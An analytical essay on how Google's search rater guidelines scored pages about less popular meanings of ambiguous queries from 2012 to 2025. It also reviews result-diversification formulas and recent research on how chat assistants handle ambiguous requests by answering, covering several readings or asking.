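In June 2012 Google's manual was still confidential and the basic task was simpler. A rater got a query and a web address, opened the page and chose one of five ratings, from Vital to Off-Topic or Useless. There was a separate label for pages that did not load or were in a language users could not read.

The Vital rating depended mostly on whether a page was official. Raters gave it to the page a user was trying to reach, or to the official page of whatever the query named, such as a company, a film or a university. The query needed a dominant interpretation, but the page did not have to be very helpful. Most people who entered [guinea pig] meant the pet, but no page could be Vital for that query because there is no official page for guinea pigs.

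Google defined the other four levels by how many users a page would help. It did much the same in May 2019, when the levels already had their current names:

| Level | June 2012 | May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Vital: the page the user wants to reach, or the official page | Fully Meets: satisfies all or almost all users completely |
| Second | Useful: very helpful for most users | Highly Meets: very helpful for many or most users |
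| Third | Relevant: helpful for many or some users | Moderately Meets: helpful for many users, or very helpful for some |
| Fourth | Slightly Relevant: not very helpful for most users, but helpful for some or few | Slightly Meets: helpful for fewer users |
| Lowest | Off-Topic or Useless: helpful for very few or no users | Fails to Meet: completely fails users, and all or almost all would want other results |

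The dominant and common classes already existed in 2012, with definitions close to today's. But there was only one class of minor interpretations, defined as those that few users have in mind. A page about a minor interpretation could get Relevant at best, and Google told raters to rate it lower the less likely they thought the interpretation was. Its examples of minor interpretations for [mercury] included a record label, an astronomy magazine, the San Jose Mercury News and a business called Mercury Marine Insurance. Google thought most American users had probably never heard of the newspaper or the insurance business.

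The common interpretations of [mercury] in 2012 were the planet, the chemical element and a car brand. The current example omits the car brand, presumably because Ford stopped making Mercury cars in early 2011 and fewer people now look for them.

The no chance class is at least as old as this handbook. Google's example was a pig from New Guinea as a meaning of [guinea pig]. Google noted that there probably are pigs in New Guinea, but that a user was extremely unlikely to have one in mind, so the only possible rating was Off-Topic or Useless.

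In 2012, Google allowed a page about a common interpretation to be rated Useful even if the page could help only a minority of users. This departed from the definitions in the table, which required a Useful page to be very helpful for most users. If the people who enter [ada] divided equally among its three common interpretations, a page about one of them could help only a third of users, and by those definitions it would be Relevant. Yet Google told raters not to lower their ratings for common interpretations. Apart from the special case of Vital, a small audience lowered the best possible rating only if the interpretation was a minor one.

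The handbook was stricter about user intents than about meanings. A page for a meaning that only some users had in mind could be rated Useful, but a page for an intent that only some users had could get Relevant at best. For example, most people who entered [tetris] wanted to play the game, and Google treated researching its history as a less likely intent, which "some or few" users would have. Google said ratings "should reflect how many users these pages would help".

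As on the current scale, pages with different faults could get the same low rating. For the query [pregnancy symptoms], Google gave a rating of Slightly Relevant to a badly written article whose author seemed to have no medical expertise. For [hot dogs], it gave the same rating to a page about the 1984 film "Hot Dog". Both times it explained that the page would not be helpful for most users.

Raters who could not decide between two ratings had to choose the lower one. They also had to guess how unlikely a minor interpretation was, so this instruction probably lowered some scores further.

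### The 2019 scale

By May 2019 Google had published the manual and was asking raters to imagine a user holding a smartphone. It still defined minor interpretations as those that few users have in mind, but the scale had changed so that a page's quality could partly make up for a smaller audience. Moderately Meets covered results that were helpful for many users or very helpful for some.

This resembles the multiplication rule in the previous section, where a page's score is its helpfulness times the share of users who want the meaning it addresses. Raters did no arithmetic, and the levels were too coarse to distinguish a share of 40 percent from one of 45. But a page could still score lower if it was less helpful or if fewer users wanted the meaning it addressed.

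For queries with several meanings, Google advised raters to give Highly Meets to a very helpful result for a dominant interpretation. A very helpful result for a common interpretation could get Highly Meets or Moderately Meets, "depending on how likely the interpretation is". For a "very minor" interpretation, even a very helpful result might get only Slightly Meets or lower, because few users might be interested in it. Results for no-chance interpretations got Fails to Meet.

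That left out interpretations that were minor but not very minor. The general definitions suggest Slightly Meets for these too, since that level was for results that helped fewer users.

The next table shows the best rating that a page about each kind of interpretation could normally get in three editions.

| Interpretation | June 2012 | May 2019 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | Vital | Fully Meets | Fully Meets |
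| Common | Useful | Highly Meets or Moderately Meets, depending on likelihood | Highly Meets |
| Minor | Relevant, or lower if less likely | Slightly Meets or lower if very minor | Highly Meets if reasonable, Slightly Meets if unlikely |
| No chance | Off-Topic or Useless | Fails to Meet | Fails to Meet |

Between 2012 and 2019, Google became less generous to less popular meanings, so it did not move steadily toward its current rule. Common interpretations were no longer exempt from a reduction, and the best rating that Google mentioned for a minor interpretation fell from the third level to the fourth. The focus on phones may have contributed, though Google did not give this explanation. A small screen shows only a few results at once, so a result that hardly anyone wants gets in the way of more people.

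The highest level also came to depend more on how many users a result satisfied. In 2012, Apple's homepage could be rated Vital for [apple] because the company was the dominant interpretation, even though Google said some users wanted the fruit. Fully Meets, the later highest level, has been harder to justify for such a query because the result must satisfy all or almost all users.

### The insurance company under two scales

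A single page can illustrate the difference between the 2019 and 2025 scales. Suppose an American enters [mercury] and gets a page about the insurance company. The page is very helpful to the company's customers, who make up 12 percent of the people entering that query (the same invented share as before).

In 2019 a rater would first have had to decide whether 12 percent was "some" users or "few". If she chose "few", the insurance company was a minor interpretation and the page would probably get Slightly Meets. If she chose "some", it was a common interpretation and the page could get Moderately Meets, because it was very helpful for some users. Highly Meets would have been hard to justify, since it was for results that were very helpful for many or most users.

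In 2025 Google lists the insurance company as a reasonable minor interpretation, so the same page gets Highly Meets. That is one or two levels higher than before, although the page is no better and its share of users has not grown.

The change can also reverse the order of two pages. Suppose a second page, about the planet, is helpful but not outstanding. In 2019 it would get Moderately Meets because it was helpful for many users. That is one level above the insurance page if the rater considered insurance a minor interpretation, and equal to it if she considered insurance a common one. In 2025 the planet page still gets Moderately Meets but ranks below the insurance page.

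The older scale would also have given a varied list of results a lower score. In the simplified measure from the previous section, Highly Meets counts as 3 and a query's score is the average of its ten results. Ten very helpful pages about the planet score 3. Replacing the tenth with the page about insurance lowers the average to 2.8 under the 2019 scale, or to 2.9 if the rater chose Moderately Meets, but leaves it at 3 under the 2025 scale. Google may have had other ways to reward variety in 2019, such as experiments in which raters compare whole lists.

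The 2019 scale had the advantage of recording that more people wanted the planet than the insurance company. Engineers using the current scale have to learn that from another source, such as clicks.

A Moderately Meets rating from 2019 could mean either that a page was fairly good and served many people, or that it was excellent and served only some. An engineer who wanted to improve the results would need to know which, because a fairly good page might need to be replaced with a better one, while an excellent page about a less popular meaning might only need to appear lower in the list.

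### When Google changed the rule

In May 2019, the manual's introduction told raters that good search engines give results that are helpful for users in their language and locale, and that raters must represent those users. It said little about variety. By December 2022, the introduction had a new opening about the purpose of a search engine, which said that when a search could mean many things, the results should be varied enough to reflect "the natural diversity of meanings and points of view".

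In the December 2022 edition, Google also told raters that users' experiences and needs may differ from their own, and that they should not base ratings on personal opinions or preferences. Neither point was in the 2019 introduction. By 2022, Google no longer called the part about user needs a guide to mobile users.

So Google had made variety an explicit goal by the end of 2022, before it revised the Needs Met definitions in November 2023. If the 2019 scoring rule was still in force until then, Google spent eleven months telling raters in the introduction that results should reflect many meanings, while having them give lower ratings to results for the less popular meanings. Raters could follow both instructions, because the introduction was about the whole set of results and the scale was about one result at a time. But their scores would have done little to encourage variety.

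Google described the November 2023 revision as a simplification with no foundational changes. The revision probably replaced the count of users with helpfulness for any reasonable interpretation, since Google said the Needs Met definitions were among the things it had simplified.

Google divided minor interpretations into reasonable and unlikely ones some time between May 2019, when it still had a single minor class, and September 2025, when the division was in place. November 2023 is the most likely date for this change too, because raters needed to know which interpretations were unreasonable to apply a scale that treats all reasonable ones alike. But Google's change log for January 2025 lists expanded guidance on minor interpretations and intents, so it may have added or rewritten the definitions then. The word "expanded" suggests, but doesn't prove, that Google was explaining an existing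 rule at greater length.

In 2012, Google already told raters to lower their ratings for "unlikely user intents" but not for "reasonable user intents". In December 2022, it used the phrase "reasonable interpretation" in a rule about when a search engine may show harmful results. Google later applied the distinction between reasonable and unlikely to minor interpretations, and let the reasonable ones score as high as common ones.

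### How large the change was

Google called the 2023 revision a simplification, which is a fair description of the change to the raters' work. In 2019, a rater had to decide whether a result served most, many, some or fewer users, and each answer could lead to a different score. On the current scale, a rater only has to decide whether an interpretation is reasonable and then judge how helpful the page is to users who intend it.

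Much of the older system also remains. The scale still has the five levels it had in 2019, and "no chance" interpretations still get the lowest rating. Most results for queries with a single clear meaning would probably get the same rating as before. Even the page about the film "Hot Dog" has stayed on the second-lowest level, rated Slightly Relevant in 2012 as a minor interpretation and Slightly Meets today as an unlikely one.

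The claim that nothing foundational changed is harder to accept for ambiguous queries. The 2019 scale measured roughly how much a result would help everyone who entered the query, taken together. For reasonable interpretations, the current scale measures how much it would help the people who have that interpretation in mind. The two scales can therefore rank the same two pages in opposite orders. Google may have meant only that the manual as a whole had not changed much, which would be reasonable, since most of it is about other subjects.

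It is unclear how much the revision changed actual scores, because Google has not published a comparison of ratings of the same results from before and after it. Some raters in 2019 may already have been generous to less popular meanings, and some may have kept counting users after the definitions changed.

Google also kept the count of users in the definitions of Fully Meets and Fails to Meet, the two ends of the scale, and changed only the three levels between them. This probably explains why the definition of Fails to Meet, read literally, conflicts with the high ratings that good pages about minor interpretations can now get.

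The older approach may also explain some odd comments in the current examples. Google says that an encyclopedia article is not very helpful for [cafeteria] because most users want a place to eat. It reasoned the same way in the 2012 and 2019 editions, under which a result could score lower just because most users wanted something else. A rater who learns from such examples today could easily pick up the old rule along with the new one.

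## Where the guidelines overrule likelihood

Google usually asks raters to estimate what users mean. For a few kinds of query, it instead tells them what to assume, even if the assumption is wrong for many users.

### Queries that may be asking for pornography

The clearest case is a rule for queries that have both a pornographic and an innocent meaning. Google (2025) calls these "possible porn intent" queries and gives [breast] and [sex] as examples. Raters must treat the innocent meaning as dominant, "even though some or many users may be looking for porn". For [breast], they assume that users want information about health or anatomy.

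Under this rule, Google rates a pornographic page Fails to Meet for the query [breasts]. Without the rule, a meaning that many users have in mind would be a common interpretation, and a very helpful page about it could get Highly Meets.

The example is harsher than the rule seems to require. A dominant interpretation does not normally keep other meanings from scoring well. If raters only had to assume that most users wanted anatomy, pornography could still be a common or minor interpretation. The example in effect treats it as a no chance interpretation, although Google accepts that many users may want it.

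Other rules apply when the user's intent is clear. Raters give a pornographic page Fails to Meet if users do not want pornography, as with [toys] or [how tall is a camel]. Google explains that "uninvited porn is a very bad experience for many users". When users do want it, raters judge the page by how helpful it is, and a page that fits a request for explicit pictures can get Moderately Meets or Highly Meets.

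Raters still have to check that the page fits the query. For [freeones], the name of a pornographic website, that site's homepage gets Fully Meets and a different pornographic site gets Fails to Meet. A page that tries to install malicious software should get a low rating even if it has the pictures the user is looking for.

Google's list of clearly innocent queries also includes [mature women], [gay people] and [people kissing], which might not qualify on a strict count of what users want. Pornographic sites use "mature" as a category, so some people who type [mature women] are probably looking for pornography. The list makes more sense as a decision about how to treat these words than as a count of users. Someone who searches for [gay people] should not get results that treat gay people as a kind of pornography, whatever other users mean by the query.

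### Harmful and offensive results

Google says that search results should never surprise people with upsetting, offensive or disturbing content. Raters give a Fails to Meet rating to several kinds of content besides pornography if the user is clearly not looking for it. These include spam, untrustworthy pages, harmfully misleading information, and content harmful to individuals or particular groups.

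Google's rule on harmful content covers only users who clearly did not ask for it, so when a query is unclear, the rater must use the ordinary scale. A rule that harmful content fails unless the user clearly asked for it would have settled these cases. Pornography is different because the rule for [breast] specifies what raters should assume.

An earlier edition had a similar rule for offensive subjects. Google (2019) described queries as "Upsetting-Offensive tolerant" when the user seemed to be asking for offensive content or willing to see it. Raters had to assume that the dominant intent behind such a query was educational. They assumed that users who entered [did the holocaust happen?] wanted accurate information about the Holocaust or Holocaust denial. They treated the statement [women are evil] like the question [are women evil], as coming from someone who wanted to understand why people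 say such things.

To be rated Highly Meets, an informational result had to help users understand why the subject was offensive. It also had to come from a highly trustworthy source, unless the query clearly sought an alternative viewpoint.

Google warned raters not to assume that people who enter these queries hold offensive views or want to have them confirmed. That was fair, since a student and a Holocaust denier can type the same question. But raters also had no data showing that most users wanted to be educated. The rule to assume they did gave users the benefit of the doubt and kept Holocaust-denial pages from scoring well. In the current edition, raters on some tasks still mark results as Upsetting-Offensive, but the section on that label no longer includes the assumption about intent.

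### Accuracy and expert consensus

A result can address the right meaning of a query and still fail because it is false. For [what is wedding in spanish], Google rates a block with the answer "mañana", which means "tomorrow", as Fails to Meet. A block that credits Werner Bösendörfer with inventing stairs gets the same rating for [who invented stairs]. Under the general rule, raters *may* use Fails to Meet for incorrect information, but the examples suggest that a result that gets a simple fact wrong should rarely be rated higher.

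These two examples don't really conflict with likelihood, because hardly anybody wants a wrong translation. The query [who is hitler's daughter] is harder, because some people who enter it have probably heard the story that Angela Merkel, the former German chancellor, is Hitler's daughter, and want to read it. Google rates a blog post making that claim Fails to Meet. It assumes users are asking for the truth, and suggests that a better result might confirm that Hitler had no children or describe the novel *Hitler's Daughter*.

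Google allows an informational page on medicine or science to be rated Highly Meets only if it represents well-established expert consensus, unless the user is clearly seeking an alternative viewpoint. A search for [arguments for a flat earth] would presumably qualify for this exception, while [shape of the earth] would not. A page that departs from the consensus cannot get the highest ratings, but it does not automatically get the lowest. Its rating can fall further if it is untrustworthy or harmfully misleading.

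Google gives website owners similar advice. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA*, Google says that content on topics that could significantly affect people's lives must be highly accurate and consistent with expert consensus. This advice is about page quality, which raters judge without considering the query, so it applies whichever viewpoint the user wanted.

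### Requested websites

The exception for clearly requested websites works in the opposite direction, giving them Fully Meets however poor they are. It already existed in 2019, though Google had not yet added the explanation that people may search for any site. That year's examples included [stormfront.org], the address of a white supremacist forum, and Google described the user's intent as going to the site's homepage.

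Raters usually give Fails to Meet to pages in a language that most users in the locale cannot understand. But for [baidu.com] in English (US), Google gives Fully Meets to the homepage of Baidu, a Chinese search engine, because the user asked for that page, whether or not they can read it.

This exception agrees with likelihood, since nearly everybody who types a site's address wants that site. It overrules Google's usual concern for quality.

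### Unequal costs

Google does not say how it weighs the users who want a result against those who do not. A possible explanation for several of these rules is that some unwanted results do much more harm than others. The calculation below is a reconstruction, not Google's stated reasoning.

Suppose a search engine shows a result to everyone who enters a query, and a share p of them want it. Each user who wants the result gains g, and each of the others loses h. The average benefit per user is:

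p × g − (1 − p) × h

Showing the result is worthwhile only if this is greater than zero, which means that:

p > h / (g + h)

If the gain and the harm are equal, the threshold is 0.5, so more than half of users have to want the result. If g is 1 and h is 9, the threshold is 0.9. If 60 percent of the people who enter [breast] wanted pornography, the average benefit of showing it would be 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9, or −3, because the harm to the other 40 percent would outweigh the gain to the majority.

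The same formula can explain why Google is lenient toward harmless minor interpretations. A user who wants the planet Mercury loses very little by scrolling past a link about boat engines. If g is 1 and h is 0.05, the threshold is just under 5 percent. With the invented shares used earlier for [mercury], the boat engine company passes with 6 percent and the British aircraft fails with 0.1 percent. These values of g and h were chosen to give that result, so they aren't evidence that Google reasons this way, but they show that one principle could produce both the lenient rule for boat engines and the strict one for pornography.

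It also fits Google's treatment of clear requests. When a user openly asks for pornography, p is close to 1 and the result passes even a very high threshold. Someone who types the address of an offensive forum is also unlikely to be shocked to see it.

The formula does not explain everything, because it assumes that people benefit from getting what they want. A scam or a false cure can hurt the people looking for it, so the rules on accuracy and consensus must also rest on the difference between what users mean and what is good for them. Under the requested-website exception, by contrast, raters honor a request even for a site that turns out to be a scam.

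### Whose meaning counts

An obvious objection is that these rules replace the user's meaning with the company's judgment. A person who types [breast] wanting pornography has not made a mistake, and many others may mean the same thing, but Google has decided that raters should not count them.

Users made a similar complaint about the search engine itself in December 2012, when Google changed its image search to show explicit pictures only to people who specifically looked for them. TechRadar's *No, Google didn't get rid of porn* quotes one user who saw the change as a reason to stop using Google. The business news site Bizcommunity reported that Google meant to be conservative when a term had several meanings. One of Google's examples was "boobs", which can mean fools or mistakes as well as breasts.

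The wording of the raters' rule strengthens the objection. For [breast], raters must call the non-pornographic meaning dominant whether or not most users have it in mind, so a policy about what to show looks like a fact about users. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that pornography was useless to everyone who entered the query.

Google's engineers have other evidence besides the scores, though. Raters must flag every pornographic page, whatever the query, so engineers can find the low ratings that the policy on pornography may have caused. They could also use clicks in live experiments to see how many users were disappointed.

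The usual reply to the objection is that a user whose meaning the rule excludes can search again in clearer words. Google gave this reply in 2012, when a company representative said that people looking for adult content could still find it but "may need to be more explicit" if their terms were ambiguous (Scientific American, *Google Tweaks Image Search to Make Porn Harder to Find*). Albert Choi, a Google employee, said much the same to users who complained on a help forum (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Changes How You Search For Porn*, 2012).

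Both statements were about image search, but the reply also applies to the rating rules, because a pornographic page can get a high rating when the user clearly asks for pornography. Users also have some control over explicit content through SafeSearch, which they can set to Filter, Blur or Off, according to Google's help page.

The person who wants anatomy could also be more explicit and type [breast anatomy], so the fact that people can rephrase does not settle which group should have to. What happens before the second search matters more. Someone who wanted pornography and got a medical diagram has lost a few seconds, while someone who wanted the diagram and got pornography has already seen it, perhaps at work or with a child in the room.

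If the user can find the pornography by rephrasing the query, showing it at once only saves them a second search, so g is small. With g at 0.25 instead of 1, and h still at 9, the threshold rises from 0.9 to about 0.97.

The reply that users can rephrase is weaker when they cannot tell that something is missing. A person who wanted pornography will notice at once that a page about anatomy is not what they meant. A patient who sees only pages that follow the medical consensus may never learn that some specialists disagree, and so not think to search for their views. The consensus is usually the better guide for that patient, but the reason for favoring it has to be that it is right more often.

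For an obvious misspelling such as [federal expres], Google's raters go by what the user meant. But for [micheal jordan], Google tells them to respect the spelling and to consider Michael Jordan, the basketball player, an unlikely minor interpretation. Only users looking for the player can rephrase this query by changing the spelling, because those looking for a Micheal Jordan have already typed the name correctly.

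That may be far from true of the people who type the query. Suppose a million people search for the basketball player in a month and one in a hundred of them misspells his first name as "Micheal", while 2,000 people search for other men who are named Micheal Jordan. The player would then account for 10,000 of the 12,000 searches for "Micheal Jordan", or about 83 percent, which would make him the dominant interpretation by Google's definition.

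A good defense of the rule, though Google doesn't offer it, would be that some searchers can rephrase more easily than others. A basketball fan can correct the spelling and search again, but someone looking for a man named Micheal Jordan has already spelled his name correctly and may not know what else to add.

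## A list of results and a single answer

A list of search results can serve people who mean different things by the same words. A basketball fan who types [micheal jordan] may not need to correct the spelling. If the results include a link to the player among the links to other men with that name, the fan can click it. A chat assistant usually sends one response, so a user who gets an answer about the wrong Jordan has no other result to choose from.

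### Why raters can score each result alone

Google relies on the search engine to provide variety in the results, so no single page has to cover every meaning of a query. A rater can give a page about the element mercury a high rating even though some users want the planet.

For example, users in Belmont, California, who enter [dmv] are looking for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Google says most of them want to either visit a nearby office or use the website, perhaps to renew a license. One result shows two nearby offices and another is the website. Together they would satisfy nearly everyone, and the rater can judge each one without knowing whether the other is on the page.

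Scoring each result separately does not reward variety, but researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have developed ways to score the list as a whole.

### Ranking by probability

An older theory treated each document separately, much as Google's raters do. In 1977 Stephen Robertson, a British information scientist, set out the probability ranking principle, which he credited to William Cooper. Under this principle, a search system should list documents in order of how likely each is to be relevant to the user. If the probabilities are as accurate as the available data allow, this order gives the best results on average. The argument assumes that the usefulness of one document does not depend on which others the user has already seen.

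Robertson's paper also included a counterexample from Cooper. Suppose 150 people enter the same query. Any one of nine documents would satisfy 100 of them, and only a tenth document would satisfy the other 50. Each of the nine has a two in three chance of being relevant, and the tenth has a one in three chance, so the principle ranks the tenth last. The 50 people who need it must then get through nine useless documents. Moving it to second place doesn't affect the larger group, because they stop after the first document, and it reduces the average number of useless documents per person from three to one third.

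The same thing can happen with [mercury]. Suppose that 40 percent of users mean the planet, 35 percent the element, 12 percent the insurance company, 8 percent the boat engines and 5 percent something else. (These shares are invented and differ slightly from those used earlier.) Suppose also that the results page has room for three links, and that each linked page satisfies everyone who wants its subject and nobody else.

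Every planet page has a 40 percent chance of being relevant and every element page has a 35 percent chance, so ranking by the principle puts planet pages in all three places. That list satisfies 40 percent of users. A list with one page each for the planet, the element and the insurance company satisfies 40 + 35 + 12 = 87 percent.

The principle fails here because the first page changes the value of the second. Users who wanted the planet are already satisfied, so anyone still looking must want something else. The element's share of those remaining users is 0.35/0.60, or about 58 percent.

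### Weighting each interpretation

Rakesh Agrawal, Sreenivas Gollapudi, Alan Halverson and Samuel Ieong, in *Diversifying Search Results* (2009), proposed choosing the set of pages most likely to include at least one that satisfies the user:

P(satisfied | S, q) = Σₘ P(m | q) × [1 − Π (1 − V(d | q, m))]

As before, P(m | q) is the share of users entering the query q who mean m. S is the set of pages, and V(d | q, m) is the probability that page d satisfies a user who means m. The product Π over the pages in S is the probability that none of them satisfies that user. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one does. The sum Σ adds these probabilities across the meanings, each weighted by its meaning's share of users.

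The formula gives the 87 percent above when pages are perfect. With imperfect pages, a second page on a popular meaning can improve the list more than a first page on a rarer one. The table shows how much each candidate for third place would add to the probability of satisfying a user if the list already has one page about the planet and one about the element.

| Candidate for third place | Each page satisfies 90% of those who want its subject | Each page satisfies 50% |
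|---|---|---|
| Second planet page | 0.036 | 0.100 |
| Second element page | 0.032 | 0.088 |
| First insurance page | 0.108 | 0.060 |

The second planet page in the first column adds 0.40 × 0.1 × 0.9, because it can help only the tenth of planet users whom the first page did not satisfy. The insurance company should get third place if pages satisfy 90% of their readers, but another planet page is the better choice if they satisfy only half.

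Finding the best set becomes slow when there are many pages to choose from. Agrawal and his colleagues therefore used a shortcut: at each step, add the page that raises the total most. The resulting set is always at least 63 percent as good as the best possible one.

They also adapted the usual measures of search quality to queries with several meanings. An *intent-aware* measure scores the list separately for the users who have each meaning in mind, then averages the scores, weighted by the shares of users:

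M-IA(list) = Σₘ P(m | q) × M(list | m)

M can be almost any ordinary measure. One of the simplest is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first useful page is at the top, 1/2 if it is second and 1/3 if it is third. If a list has a page about the planet first, the element second and the insurance company third, its intent-aware score is 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 1/2 + 0.12 × 1/3, or about 0.62. Reversing the order lowers the score to about 0.43, and a list of three planet pages scores 0.40.

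These formulas support Google's decision to let pages for different reasonable meanings get the same rating. A Needs Met rating for such a page is roughly an estimate of V, how well the page serves the people who want its subject. The share of users, P(m | q), matters only when someone combines the pages into a list. If raters lowered their scores for less popular meanings, the formula would count those shares twice.

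The calculation also requires knowing which meaning each page serves. The sliders and flags that Google describes do not record this, so engineers would have to get it elsewhere to apply such a measure to the ratings.

### Interpretations from search logs

Someone has to write the list of meanings that Agrawal and his colleagues' formula requires. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) so that research groups can test search methods on the same data. TREC needed such lists when it added a diversity task to its Web Track in 2009.

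The organizers used the logs of a commercial search engine, which can show what people meant by a query when they rephrase it or click on a result. Someone who types [mercury] and then [mercury insurance] has shown what they meant by the first query. The organizers grouped such evidence and wrote a short description of each need, which they called a subtopic. For [defender], the subtopics included an anti-spyware program, a Land Rover vehicle, an arcade game and a Chicago newspaper.

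The research groups received only the query and had to return a ranked list of pages. Assessors then judged each page against each subtopic. For the newspaper, they had to decide only whether a page would help someone who wanted it, not estimate how many people did.

The organizers tried to choose subtopics of roughly similar popularity and leave out strange ones, and their standard scoring weighted all of a query's subtopics equally. Equal weighting is simpler than estimating shares, but it can hide large differences in how many users a list serves. If the four named meanings of [mercury] had equal weights, a list that covered the planet and the insurance company would score the same as one that covered the planet and the element. With the invented shares, the first list serves 52 percent of users and the second serves 75 percent.

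Logs have their own bias, because people can click only on what the search engine shows them. A meaning missing from the results gets no clicks, although some users may still reveal it by rephrasing the query.

### Committing, covering or asking

Suppose the same people write "Tell me about mercury" to a chat assistant, in the same proportions for each meaning. The assistant can commit to one meaning, cover several in one response, or ask which one the user means. The calculation below is the author's own and assigns a value of 1 to a fully satisfying answer and 0 to a useless one.

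| Response | Average value |
|---|---|
| Commit to the planet | 0.40 |
| Cover the planet and the element | 0.75 × s |
| Ask a question that separates the four named meanings | 0.95 − c |

Here s is the quality of a response that covers two meanings, as judged by someone who wants only one of them. It is probably below 1, because that person gets less detail and has to read past the other half. Covering both meanings is better than committing to one when 0.75 × s is more than 0.40, so s must exceed about 0.53. An assistant that can write two decent paragraphs should reach that.

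Asking carries a penalty c, on the same scale, which includes the time spent reading the question and writing a reply. Asking is better than committing if c is below 0.55. If s is 0.9, covering two meanings is worth 0.675, and asking is better only if c is below 0.275. The calculation favors asking because it assumes that every user replies and that the assistant then answers perfectly.

The result depends heavily on the shares. If 95 percent of users meant the planet, committing to that meaning would score 0.95, and even a perfect question would be worth asking only if the penalty for asking were less than 0.05. Google makes a related distinction. It says that a query asks for a simple fact if most people would agree on a correct answer that fits in one or two sentences, as with [how tall is barack obama]. It says most queries, including ambiguous ones, are not like this.

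A user who gets the wrong answer can also correct the assistant. Suppose the assistant answers about the planet, and the other 60 percent of users reply that they meant something else, which subtracts k from the value to each of them. If the assistant can then satisfy everyone except the last 5 percent, this approach is worth 0.95 − 0.60 × k. When correcting the assistant takes as much effort as replying to a question, answering first is better, because the users who wanted the planet don't have to do either. Asking is better only if k is more than about 1.67 times c.

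When a chat assistant misinterprets a request, the user may have to read a long answer before seeing that it is about the wrong thing, or the assistant may already have deleted a file. Some users will not notice the error at all. It is easy to spot when the answer describes a planet instead of an insurance company, but a person who asks about a tax rule may not realize that the answer applies to a different year.

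### A system that covers several readings

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small language model to list up to five possible readings of a question, with an answer to each. In one example, a user asks a film database to "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers, so the model should list both readings and write a database query for each.

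They trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When a question had several correct answers, the score was recall, the share of those answers that the model found. When it had only one, the score was precision, the share of the model's answers that were correct. A model that gave three answers to such a question could therefore score at most one third.

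The recall score gives every reading the same weight, like the standard scoring in TREC. A model scores higher for finding more readings, but not for putting the most likely one first or leaving out those that hardly anyone intends. The training data contained correct answers but no figures for how many people intended each reading.

Saparina and Lapata tested the method on questions about short passages and on database requests, training a separate version of the model for each. The table compares each version with the same model before this training, which had only written instructions to look for ambiguity.

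| Measure | Questions about passages | Database requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions with every correct answer found, before training | 45.5% | 3.8% |
| The same, after training | 61.0% | 74.1% |
| Precision on unambiguous questions, after training | 40.7% | 74.7% |

Larger commercial models did much worse on the database requests when they had only the instructions. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, found every correct answer for 16.0 percent of the ambiguous requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 14.5 percent.

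The untrained model also tended to choose the same reading repeatedly. Saparina and Lapata gave it the database requests without mentioning ambiguity and collected ten separate attempts at each. The ten attempts never included all the correct answers to an ambiguous request. A developer who runs a model many times to discover a prompt's meanings may therefore get the same meaning each time.

The main weakness is low precision on passages. On average, about six in ten of the answers the trained model gave to an unambiguous question did not match the correct one. Training made no difference, since the untrained model was just as imprecise. Low precision would lower s in the calculation for mercury and inconvenience people whose questions were clear.

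Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses it is better to list too many plausible readings than to commit silently to a wrong one. That is reasonable for a command that could damage a database, but two unnecessary answers are a nuisance to someone who wants a quick fact.

They also compared covering with asking. In the asking version, the model wrote an open-ended clarifying question, a larger model invented the replies that different users might give, and the first model answered each reply. The best asking version recovered every correct answer for 55.3 percent of the ambiguous questions about passages and 63.4 percent of the database requests, both less than the covering method. But nobody had trained the model to ask questions, and some failures occurred because the simulated users did not give every plausible reply. The comparison also left out the time a person needs to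 read a list or answer a question.

Lists become impractical when a question has many meanings. In another collection of questions that Saparina and Lapata tried, about 7 percent had more than five meanings, and one had 41. They suggest that a clarifying question may be more appropriate in such cases.

### A system that decides whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system called REVOIR that asks a question only when it expects the reply to be worth the trouble. It requires no additional training. In their tests on ambiguous questions, it worked as follows:

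1. A language model proposes five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The system converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
2. The model drafts an answer and estimates how useful it would be under each of the five meanings.
3. It drafts five clarifying questions, simulates the user's reply to each question under each meaning, and estimates how good its answer would be after that reply.
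4. The system asks the best question if its expected value, minus the costs, is higher than the value of answering now.

The rule in the last step compares 0.95 − c with the alternatives, using estimates instead of invented figures. The length penalty for a message is zero up to a word limit that the user can set, then rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit. The probabilities come from a language model's judgment rather than counts of real users, so they could be wrong in the same way as a rater's guess.

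The first test used ambiguous questions, each paired with one of its known meanings. A second language model played a user who intended that meaning, and it also scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The table shows some of the results when REVOIR and the methods compared with it used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and the conversation ended with the assistant's answer.

| Method | Average number of questions | Score |
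|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, lowest word limits | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, highest word limits | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Ask to reduce uncertainty, highest word limits | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Answer with the correct answer supplied | 0 | 0.619 |

The fourth method chose questions by how much they would narrow the user's meaning, whether or not this would improve the answer. It asked far more questions than REVOIR did at its lowest limits and scored about the same. Narrowing the meaning helps little if the answer would be the same.

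The gains from asking were modest. At the lowest word limits, REVOIR asked roughly two questions and gained 0.042 points, or about 0.02 per question. A user willing to give up more than 0.02 points to avoid each question would have been better off with an immediate answer. The possible gain was limited, though, because the model scored only 0.619 even when it had the correct answer and just had to reword it. Two questions closed about a third of the gap between that score and the score for answering at once.

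A method that drafted 20 responses and chose among them scored higher than REVOIR in this test. It reached 0.564 with about as many questions as REVOIR at its highest limits, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that such methods needed up to two to four times as much computation to beat REVOIR.

In another version of the test, the user could reject a wrong answer and say what was wrong with it. REVOIR then asked fewer questions and relied more on corrections, as expected from the calculation for mercury when corrections take little effort. It needed two to four questions and corrections in total and scored 0.56 to 0.57. The other methods used more questions and corrections than before.

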